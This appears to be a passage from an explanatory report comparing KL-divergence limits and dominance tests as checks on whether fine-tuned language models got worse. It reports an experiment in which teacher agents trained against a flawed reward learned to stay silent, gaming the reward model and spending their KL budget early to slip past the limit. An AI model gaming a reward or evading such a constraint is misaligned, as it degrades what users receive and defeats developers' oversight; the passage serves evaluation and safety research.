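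Best-of-16 sampling dominates its base model on the score used to select outputs, at a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats. A KL divergence of that size would, by itself, allow a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to rise to 26%. But best-of-16 makes no output more than 16 times as likely as it was under the base model, so the rate of failures that the score doesn't capture can rise to at most 0.16%.

A model can also get worse with very little KL divergence from its base. The thousandfold increase in failures produced a divergence of only 0.0006 nats. More ordinary deterioration can be just as hard to detect. If fine-tuning raises the share of wrong answers from 50% to 51% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is 0.0002 nats, and the base model dominates the fine-tuned one on accuracy.

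Cohen and colleagues give experimental evidence that limiting KL divergence does not prevent deterioration. They trained agents, starting from the open model Mixtral, to play a teacher in a chat, and rewarded them according to how positive the student's replies were. The agents' design capped total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing, which tended to produce empty replies from the student that the reward model scored as neutral. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agents' in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agents' in 85%.

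A KL limit of 10 nats over a 256-token conversation averages only 0.04 nats per token, but the agents used most of it near the beginning. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, more of them were also likely under the original model, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. Empty messages were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit. The exact percentages matter less than the pattern, because the judge was a single, fairly weak model, and the researchers ran only a few training runs and discarded one in which the agent had learned little.

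### Choosing between them

| | KL divergence | Dominance test |
|---|---|---|
| What it can certify | A limit on how much any outcome's probability has changed | Improvement at every tested threshold of one score |
| Access needed | Both models' token probabilities | Outputs from both models and a scorer |
| Outputs needed | About 500 for 5% precision in the film-review experiment | About 7,700 per model for a gap of two percentage points near the median |
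| Main assumptions | No unseen outputs with extreme log ratios, and a known base failure rate | A score that reflects real outcomes, and enough bad outputs to compare |
| Tail failures | Covers every kind, but allows large increases | Covers only failures that the scorer recognises and the sample contains |
| Repeated fine-tuning | Limits from each round do not add up | Dominance in every round implies dominance overall |

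Both also depend on the evaluation prompts resembling the ones that users will send.

KL divergence is most useful when a developer trusts the base model, wants fine-tuning to change little, and has no good way to score the harms that matter. This might be the case for a change of tone or format. A limit on KL divergence then covers every behaviour at once, including ones that no judge could recognise. Cohen and colleagues note that a finite KL divergence also keeps outcomes impossible if they were impossible under the base model, though this helps less with language models, which give almost every text some probability. They also prove that a limit on total variation distance (roughly, how much probability has moved) would be a worse safeguard, because the optimal policy would raise the probability only of actions that maximise the flawed reward.

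Testing for dominance is better than measuring KL divergence when fine-tuning is meant to change outcomes. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests should move far from its base on those requests, and a tight KL limit would prevent that improvement. If failures are common enough to measure and the scorer is reliable, a dominance test shows whether they have become rarer, however different the new outputs are.

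The dominance test and the ratio limit are worth using together because they cover different risks. Suppose a developer uses best-of-16 and establishes dominance on a separate harm rubric that had no part in choosing the outputs. The test is evidence that the harms on the rubric have become rarer. The ratio limit guarantees that a failure missing from the rubric, with a base rate of 1 in a million, has risen to at most 16 in a million. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such guarantee, but a developer can still sort the sampled outputs by log ratio and read those at the top. These are the outputs whose probability fine-tuning has raised by the largest factor, and they may include a kind of failure that the rubric left out.
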